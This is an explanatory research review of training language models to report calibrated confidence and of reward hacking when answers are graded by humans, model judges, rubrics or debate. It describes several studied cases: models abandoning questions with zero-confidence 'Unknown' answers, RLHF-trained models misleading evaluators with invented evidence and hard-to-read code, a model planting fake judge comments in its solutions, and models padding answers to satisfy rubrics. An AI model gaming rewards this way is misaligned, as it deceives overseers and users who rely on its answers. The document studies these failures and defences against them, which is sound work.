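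Suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being right. The average reward is then

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. When it does so, the model's average reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

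If the chatbot's best answer to the tenant has a 60% chance of being right, the average rewards are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.36 |
| 40% | 0.32 |
| 0% | 0 |

Under right-or-wrong grading, the same answer would earn 0.6 whatever confidence the model stated.

### When a deliberately wrong answer earns more

Rewarding only calibration can produce a useless model, because a model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. When Damani and colleagues applied the Brier penalty alone to a model they had already trained for accuracy, it began giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

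Adding a reward for correctness does not always solve this. Another common proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, uses the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Combined with a correctness reward of 1, a right answer earns 1 + ln *q* and a wrong one earns ln(1 − *q*). With a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 60% earns on average

0.6 × (1 + ln 0.6) + 0.4 × ln 0.4 ≈ −0.07

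A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns ln 1 = 0, which is better. The same is true whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. At any stated confidence, the penalty for a right answer may exceed the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the correctness reward. At 1% confidence, the Brier penalty is about 0.98 for a right answer and almost nothing for a wrong one, so a correctness reward of 1 is slightly larger than the difference. The logarithmic penalty for a right answer at 1% is about 4.6, so a reward of 1 is too small.

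The Brier penalty also fails the condition if the developer gives it too much weight. If the penalty is doubled, a model that states the true probability *p* earns 2*p*² − *p* on average, which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that models do exploit such rewards, a behaviour they call confidence reward hacking. They trained a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on several sets of questions. In one set, based on the HotpotQA benchmark, the model had to combine facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. Another, DeepMath, consisted of maths problems. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly after training.

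| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

On HotpotQA, the double penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory's prediction that the model will give up on questions it is unlikely to answer correctly. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

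The theory fits the complete collapse on DeepMath less well, because the model could learn to solve about half of the easy problems. The model may have learned to give up before it had practised enough to make trying worthwhile.

Models also do not always hack a reward that allows it. On the original HotpotQA questions, with no paragraphs removed, accuracy was between 64% and 66% with all four rewards. Damani and colleagues also saw no hacking with the logarithmic penalty on their own version of HotpotQA, although accuracy was slightly lower than with the Brier penalty (59.5% against 62.1%). They did see hacking in an artificial task with a low chance of success, where the model saw at most five draws and had to predict which of five outcomes would be drawn next. With the logarithmic penalty, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, whereas with the Brier penalty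 it was right 34.4% of the time.

Developers can make the logarithmic penalty safe by giving it less weight and keeping confidence from getting too close to 0 or 1. Tan and colleagues reduced its weight to about a fifth, which satisfies the condition at any confidence above about 0.5%. Accuracy stayed close to the level reached with correctness training.

### The same reward from exam scoring

Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule also leads to the same reward. Under their rule, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" earns 0. This is meant to produce a model that answers only when its confidence is above *t*, which they call behavioural calibration.

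Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to train this behaviour directly. They chose a random threshold for each maths problem, stated it in the prompt and scored the response accordingly. The model did not learn to use the threshold. It abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and too much even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

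They then asked the model to state a confidence *q* and scored it as if it faced every threshold at once, answering at thresholds below *q* and abstaining at those above. The calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply each score by 1 − *t* and add *t*. A right answer now earns 1, abstaining earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0. The best choice at each threshold stays the same.
2. Average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Those below *q* contribute *q* × *c*, and those above *q* contribute (1 − *q*²)/2.
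3. Double the result and subtract 1, which leaves 2*qc* − *q*².

This is 2*q* − *q*², or 1 − (1 − *q*)², for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. Both equal *c* − (*q* − *c*)², the reward that Damani and colleagues used, where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The first step matters because it limits the penalty at high thresholds. Averaging the original scores instead gives *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. The best *q* is still *p*, but overstating confidence now lowers the average reward more than understating it by the same amount. If *p* is 60%, stating 80% lowers the average reward by 0.077, while stating 40% lowers it by 0.038. With the Brier penalty, either mistake lowers it by 0.04.

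The tenant would prefer a model that errs towards underconfidence, because she loses so much by acting on a wrong answer. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, rewards that penalised overconfidence more heavily generally produced less overconfident models. However, the reward from the unscaled average lowered accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, even though in theory it never favours a wrong answer. The proofs show which behaviour gets the highest reward, but not whether training will produce it.

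### Results inside and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter base model, on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two-thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They trained another copy of the model on 15,000 maths problems. Each cell below gives accuracy, then calibration error in percentage points.

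| Training and test | Original model | Trained for correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same kind of question | 39.7%, 53 | 63.0%, 37 | 62.1%, 3 |
| HotpotQA, six other tests | 53.3%, 40 | 53.9%, 46 | 56.2%, 21 |
| Maths, same kind of question | 56.1%, 39 | 72.9%, 26 | 72.7%, 10 |
| Maths, five other tests | 47.8%, 45 | 52.5%, 49 | 50.9%, 25 |

The model trained only for correctness stated a confidence of 90% or more for almost every HotpotQA question. On the same kind of question, RLCR kept nearly all of the accuracy gain and made the stated confidence far more accurate. On other tests, it roughly halved the calibration error to an average of 21 or 25 points, which is still too large for a user who requires 90% confidence.

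RLCR also helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. After HotpotQA training, discrimination was 0.69 on the same kind of question and 0.68 on other tests, compared with 0.50, or chance, for correctness training. In the earlier example, the tenant could gain about £5 per question at a discrimination of 0.69. After maths training, discrimination on other tests was only 0.60.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. When the researchers asked the correctness-trained model for this analysis first, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model's error rose from 3 to 9 points when they told it to skip the analysis.

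Wu and colleagues used the same reward to train Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on maths problems. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. Its accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% after correctness training. Calibration error was 18 points instead of 56, and discrimination was 0.90 instead of 0.79. GPT-5 solved far more of the problems (68.0%), but its discrimination was lower (0.71). The researchers had only prompted GPT-5 to state its confidence, not trained it to do so.

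The same small model then answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used. Its discrimination was 0.70, up from 0.56 before training. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that carries over to subjects the model knows little about. But the model was right only 5.8% of the time. Its calibration error fell from 82 points to 46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but this was still too high for users to safely rely on the model's stated confidence.

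A separate estimator can also supply the confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether the first one's answers were right. Its calibration error was 7 points on HotpotQA and 24 on other tests, not much worse than RLCR, but it required training and running two large models. Wu and colleagues took the confidence from a network that their training algorithm already used to predict the reward. Its calibration error was 6 points on BeyondAIME, a third of the error in the model's stated confidence, but 67 points on SimpleQA, much worse than the stated confidence. An estimator trained on one kind of question may rely on signs that are poor predictors of correctness on other kinds.

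### Adding confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and training with the Brier penalty still rewards it for being confident. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) asks the model for two numbers, its confidence in the answer (*q*) and its confidence in the reasoning (*r*). It uses the same reward as RLCR but subtracts a further penalty. For a right answer, this penalty is proportional to (*q* − *r*)², so the model loses points for being more confident in the answer than in the reasoning. For a wrong answer, it is proportional to *r*².

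The table compares the methods after training on maths, again giving accuracy and then calibration error. The second model is a version of Llama with eight billion parameters.

| Model and test | Correctness only | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 56.9%, 40 | 54.8%, 22 | 56.5%, 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other tests | 47.6%, 50 | 46.0%, 20 | 47.3%, 16 |
| Llama-8B, maths | 59.5%, 35 | 52.1%, 29 | 56.7%, 25 |
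| Llama-8B, other tests | 40.5%, 53 | 42.1%, 28 | 43.3%, 19 |

RLCR reduced accuracy more here than in Damani and colleagues' experiments, especially with Llama, whose maths accuracy fell by more than seven points. RL-ARC recovered most of this loss and was better calibrated in every row.

However, RL-ARC's average reward is no longer highest when the model states its true probability of being right, *p*. If both extra penalties have a weight of *λ*, the best probability to state is *p*/[1 + *λp*(1 − *p*)]. With a weight of 0.5 and a 60% chance of being right, that is about 54%. Part of the better calibration may therefore come from a general push towards lower confidence, which helps an overconfident model but would hurt a well-calibrated one. Lee and Lee's experiments give some evidence that the method does more than this. With another model, Qwen3-8B, discrimination on maths rose from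 0.76 to 0.83, and lowering every stated probability equally would not change discrimination.

No program graded the reasoning itself in training. The model learned *r* only from whether the final answer was right.

### Training only the stated confidence

Developers can also train a model's stated confidence without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer a question and then state a percentage. As it begins to state the percentage, the model gives a probability to each number from 0 to 100. For each number *i*, the method calculates the Brier penalty (*c* − *i*/100)², where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training adjusts the model to lower the average of these penalties, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the answer is wrong, any probability on "99" adds a lot to the average, while probability on "5" adds almost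 nothing. Over many questions, the model does best by putting all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

The calculation covers all 101 numbers at once, so the model does not have to try them one by one. ConfTuner needed only 2,000 questions with one answer each, and training took four minutes on four graphics processors. Li and colleagues tested it on HotpotQA and four other benchmarks. Average calibration error fell from 28 to 11 points for a Llama model and from 44 to 19 for a Mistral model, but only from 38 to 29 for Qwen2.5-7B.

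The method scores the model's stated confidence after the model has answered, so it offers no reward for answering wrongly on purpose. It also doesn't teach the model to answer better. A developer could use it on a finished model, or to estimate confidence in the answers of someone else's model. Li and colleagues trained Llama to judge GPT-4o's answers, and Llama's calibration error was 10 points, compared with 16 when GPT-4o stated its own confidence.

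Training the answer and the confidence together may still have an advantage. Damani and colleagues took a model they had trained for correctness and then trained only its analysis and confidence. On HotpotQA, it had a fairly good calibration error of 8 points, but its discrimination was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. The model mostly learned how often it was right overall, not which questions it got right. The researchers suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point.

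### Long answers and lists of answers

A single confidence level is less useful for a long answer that mixes true and false claims. If a reply about the lease contains ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. The tenant needs to know which claims are doubtful.

Wu and colleagues trained a model to attach a confidence to each step of a maths solution. Their answer key covered only the final result, so they had to combine these confidences into one number that they could score. One way is to multiply them, so that ten steps at 80% each give 11%. That may be about right for the whole solution even if the model is overconfident about each step. The other way is to take the lowest confidence. The model can then reach 11% only by giving 11% to at least one step, which encourages it to identify the weakest.

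GPT-5 then judged whether each step was correct. Discrimination between right and wrong steps rose from 0.62 before training to 0.74 with multiplication and 0.79 with the lowest number. The calibration error with the lowest number was still 26 points.

This approach depends on a final result that follows from the steps. A biography or a summary of a lease has no such result, and one claim can be false while all the others are true. A person or another model would have to judge each claim separately. Tan and colleagues mention one such method, by Zhang and colleagues (2026), which gives each sentence a logarithmic reward based on whether a judge considers it factually correct.

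When a question has several plausible answers, a model can list them and state its confidence in each. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three possible diagnoses from a description of a patient. The lists included more of the correct diagnoses than three separate attempts by a model trained with RLCR to give one answer, and used less text. But the first diagnosis listed was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

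After training, the model's confidences in its three listed answers still tended to add up to 100% on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, although the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. The calibration error for the first answer was 31 points, compared with 13 for the single-answer model.

### What users and developers give up

A model that states its confidence accurately is less decisive, and users will reject some right answers as a result. Suppose half of the tenant's questions have a 95% chance of a right answer and the other half a 65% chance, for an average of 80%. If the chatbot states these chances accurately, she acts only on the first half. Over all her questions, she then gains an average of £25 per question, whereas she would lose an average of £100 if she acted on every answer. But for every 100 questions, she rejects about 33 right answers to avoid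 about 18 wrong ones.

A user who loses only as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one should act on all of these answers, for an average gain of 0.60 per question. If the model had instead learned to say "I don't know" when its confidence was below 90%, that user would average only 0.45. When the model states its confidence, each user can decide which answers to act on, instead of everyone being bound by the one threshold the model was trained to use.

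Rewarding "I don't know" also teaches a model less about how confident it should be. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they then told it to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 31 points, compared with 3 for a model trained with RLCR. The reward had taught it only whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%. They add that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop trying them and so never learn to solve them.

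RLCR can also reduce accuracy, by between almost zero and the seven points that Llama lost. One reason may be how the reward rises with the model's chance of being correct. A model that has a chance *p* of being correct, and states it accurately, earns *p*² on average. Raising that chance from 10% to 20% on a hard question therefore adds only 0.03 to the reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% on an easy one adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.10 in both cases, so the calibration reward gives the model less incentive to improve on hard questions.

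Extra training to improve the confidence analysis can reduce accuracy. Damani and colleagues trained one model on 500 examples of careful analysis before its RLCR training on maths. It had the best calibration of their maths models, but its accuracy on other tests was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning, then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. A one-line instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

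The analysis also takes time and computing power. On HotpotQA, RLCR responses were on average more than twice as long as those of the correctness-trained model.

These researchers trained only models with eight billion parameters or fewer, so it is uncertain how large the gains or losses would be for the biggest systems.

### Every reward needs an answer key

Each of these methods needs a source for *c*. ConfTuner needs a label for whether each answer was right, though not the right confidence for each question. Even the step-by-step method needs an answer key for the final result.

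Errors in the answer key or the grading also distort the confidence a model learns to state. Suppose a judge accepts one in ten wrong answers. A model with a 60% chance of being right then has a 64% chance of a good grade, and it scores highest on average by stating 64%. A program that requires an exact match rejects right answers that are worded differently, so the model learns to state too little confidence. Damani and colleagues kept only maths problems with numerical answers to avoid such mistakes.

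The tenant's question about her lease is unlikely to be in any training set, so the confidence score she sees depends on what the model learned from other questions. Researchers tested their reinforcement-learning methods on subjects outside the training data and found average calibration errors of 16 to 46 points.

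## Training on questions that have no answer key

To train a chatbot on questions like the tenant's, a developer has to get the reward from a judge, which can be a person or a model, that scores answers without knowing the right one. Confidence rewards also have to come from such a judge.

Training then makes the model better at producing answers that the judge approves. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time, and the judge approves 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The table shows two ways the model's approval rate could rise.

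| | Answers that are right | Wrong answers approved | All answers approved | Approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% | 70% | 77% |
| More accurate | 70% | 40% | 75% | 84% |
| More convincing | 60% | 60% | 78% | 69% |

The more convincing model receives the highest reward, even though it has gained no knowledge and the judge's approval is now weaker evidence that an answer is right.

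If *p* is the share of right answers, and the judge approves a share *a* of right answers and *b* of wrong ones, total approval is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Increasing accuracy by one percentage point raises approval by *a* − *b* points, which is half a point here. Increasing *b* by one point raises approval by 1 − *p* points, which is 0.4 if the model is right 60% of the time and 0.8 if it is right 20% of the time. The incentive to convince the judge is therefore strongest on hard questions and with judges who can barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

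Reward hacking means raising the reward without raising the quality it was meant to measure. Training reinforces any attempt that scores well, so reward hacking can occur without any intent to deceive.

### Human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when the reward imitates human judgement. They used two tasks with known answers and hid those answers from the people judging.

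In the reading task, a version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

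Wen and colleagues computed the training rewards automatically instead of getting them from these evaluators. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on earlier human judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

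| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval went to incorrect answers. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The average increase in evaluators' error rates was statistically significant in all three cases (p = 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049). Evaluators spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort.

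Before training, the reading model sometimes began its argument in favour of one answer and ended it in favour of the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programming model's code became harder to read after training, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed an evaluator's first test.

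Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, and evaluators judged the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved increased much less than it had with the reward that imitated human judgement. The imperfect reward, and not just reinforcement learning itself, was therefore an important reason the earlier models became so misleading.

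A developer may not notice the problem, because spot checks depend on the same human judgement. Wen and colleagues tested a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the models in their own study.

Both models had only seven billion parameters, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. The study also used imitations of human approval in training, as most developers do, so its results reflect the combined effect of people's weaknesses in judging answers and the imitations' errors.

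### Approval from a model

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also use one model to judge another, which they call reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Researchers later found in experiments that model judges are vulnerable to reward hacking too.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution eight times and voted on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of votes in favour. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

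Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The researchers also had the judge compare two solutions, as people do when they supply preferences for training. This led to reward hacking even sooner, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness.

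### Rubrics

A developer can give the judge a written list of criteria, called a rubric, instead of asking for an overall verdict. Training then works as it does with an answer key, except that each attempt gets its reward like this:

1. A person or a model writes criteria for the question and gives each one a weight.
2. The judge, usually another model, marks each criterion as met or not met.
3. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight.

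Suppose a rubric for the tenant's question gives 3 points for stating the notice period, 2 for saying whether the lease allows early departure, and 1 for suggesting professional advice. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria earns 4/6, or 0.67. Narrow criteria like these are easier for a judge to apply consistently than a broad question such as "Is this a good reply?", and the developer can see where each point came from. But an answer that states the wrong notice period still earns the first 3 points, because the criterion as written doesn't require the period to be correct.

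Doctors and other experts can write rubrics, but that takes time. In *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026), the model generates the rubric instead. It first answers a question several times. A copy of the original model then combines the attempts into one answer and turns that answer into at least five criteria. A separate judge scores each attempt against these criteria.

Jayalath and colleagues tested this on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, holding out 500 for testing with rubrics designed by physicians. The trained models' single answers were as good as or better than the original models' combined answers, and needed about a ninth of the computing power. Combining attempts can correct mistakes that appear in only some of them, but a mistake that appears in every attempt can become one of the criteria.

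### Weak judges and stronger judges

Open-ended questions have no answer key that could reveal reward hacking, so researchers compare the judge used in training with stronger judges that the model never trained against. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions and used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the stronger judges.

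The researchers repeated the training with two judges. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria before training began. GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run, agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had just begun to mark as met were rejected by all three panel members.

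| Training judge | Medical, newly credited but rejected by panel | Science, newly credited but rejected by panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, the panel found that most of the apparent new progress was false. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weaker judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving until the end.

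Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer contained only some of them. In about 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or just the right general topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

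A model's score can also rise on benchmarks it was not trained on while its answers get worse. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. For the largest model's answers to medical questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. By then, the gap between the two judges had widened from 29 points to 44.

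The widening of the gap matters more than its size. If GPT-4o-mini only scored answers higher by a fixed amount, the two scores would rise and fall together. The gap could also widen because the stronger judge's errors changed as the answers changed, but the researchers found direct signs of reward hacking too. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content.

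### Planting a known bias

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added a bias on purpose. They took an ordinary rubric score as the reward and added 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They tried four features on each of two sets of questions.

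In six of the eight cases, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to begin earlier when good answers already contained the feature more often than bad ones, perhaps because training reinforced the feature along with the good answers. In the other two cases, the models did not learn to exploit the bonus during the experiment.

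On HealthBench, a four-billion-parameter model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with no planted bias. After training with a bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1, lower than before training. These scores also come from a rubric and a judge, but the bonus was the only planned difference between the two training runs.

### Faults in the rubric itself

A better judge cannot fix a rubric that leaves out something important. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with the stronger training judge, when using the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% of prompts.

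They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that penalised unwanted content or required the judge to check whether a claim was true. Listing what an answer about a lease should mention is much easier than listing every false statement it might make. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics, so their evidence for this explanation is only a correlation.

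This trade-off is bad for a user who cannot check the answer. The tenant may find a longer, more complete reply more convincing, just as participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were more confident in longer explanations that were no more informative.

### Reducing the gap

When the panel compared answers without a rubric, the medical model's loss of overall quality was roughly half as large with a stronger training judge. The loss on science questions fell even more, from 1.65 points to 0.31.

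Developers can also stop training earlier, but they can't use the training judge's score to decide when. Mahmoud and colleagues instead had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to them without the rubric. The difference shrank as the model learned what the rubric required. This signal closely followed the panel's score during each run (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. It requires no stronger judge, but it measures only how well the model has learned the rubric, so it cannot detect faults in the rubric.

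Yang and colleagues instead changed the rubric during training. Their method, rubric dropout, ignores a random selection of each question's criteria at each step but always keeps at least three. It scores all attempts at a question on the same shortened rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. The method requires no extra calls to the judge.

Suppose one answer leads the average by 5 points because it meets a single heavily weighted criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of five criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2.5 points. The first lead is either 5 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2.5, while the second has a standard deviation of about 1.1. Dropout should therefore make the reward less steady for a trick that satisfies one criterion than for a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and have not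 established that it explains their results.

The table covers steps 400 to 600, after most of the models had passed their peak. Each cell gives the stronger judge's score, then the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected.

| Model and questions | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2%, 40% | 29.2%, 39% | 30.1%, 37% |
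| 8B, science | 50.4%, 37% | 56.8%, 30% | 57.4%, 30% |
| 4B, medical | 23.2%, 47% | 23.9%, 46% | 26.2%, 41% |
| 4B, science | 41.6%, 47% | 47.0%, 40% | 43.7%, 43% |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3%, 58% | 18.0%, 53% | 16.3%, 55% |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4%, 48% | 36.8%, 45% | 37.8%, 44% |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline rather than raising the peak. With 50% dropout, the largest model's science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with about 22 points without dropout. In the medical test, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than no dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

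Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it further improved the stronger judge's score for every model size and subject.

Yang and colleagues ran each condition once, as did Mahmoud and colleagues, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. According to the stronger judge, the training judge wrongly credited about 30% of all criteria even in the best results in the table.

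### Why a flaw may be easier to show than an answer is to find

Working out whether the tenant can leave early may require reading her whole lease and knowing the law. If the chatbot says she can, a critic might refute it by quoting one clause that forbids leaving in the first six months. The judge then only has to check that clause. Similarly, one wrong step can invalidate a long proof, and one failed test can show that a program is wrong.

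In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using this difference in a method called debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge who may know less than either of them. A critic can also point out what an answer leaves out, which the tenant could not discover by checking only the statements in it.

Debate does not remove the judge's weaknesses. The critic can invent a clause, or raise an objection that sounds serious but is irrelevant, and a judge who doesn't check will believe it. A false argument can also be so long or complicated that even an honest critic cannot point to a simple flaw.

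### Grading answers with a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model, acting as judge, to grade a stronger model's answers. The stronger model proposed and argued for answers to 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the proposer. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the proposer's answer and argument.

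They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight. For wrong answers, F1 combines the share that the judge catches with the share of its "wrong" verdicts that are correct. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for right answers.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater and judge | Change with critic | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | below 0.001 |
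| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | below 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | below 0.01 |

In the three successful pairs, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before, so the critic improved their judgement rather than just making them stricter. Approving fewer wrong answers is the more useful improvement for training, because approving a wrong answer reinforces the mistake.

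Elasky and colleagues found that success required a critic that was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked much less once they had a critic's input.

These conditions are a well-supported guess rather than a rule, because they are based on only five pairs. The benefit also depended on the instructions. A simpler prompt reduced the first pair's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

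### Training through debate

A critic that helps before training may become less honest once it is rewarded for winning. Kenton and colleagues tested this with the maths problems and the weaker judge described earlier, training one model to play both roles. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes that favoured the solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If six of eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

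| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

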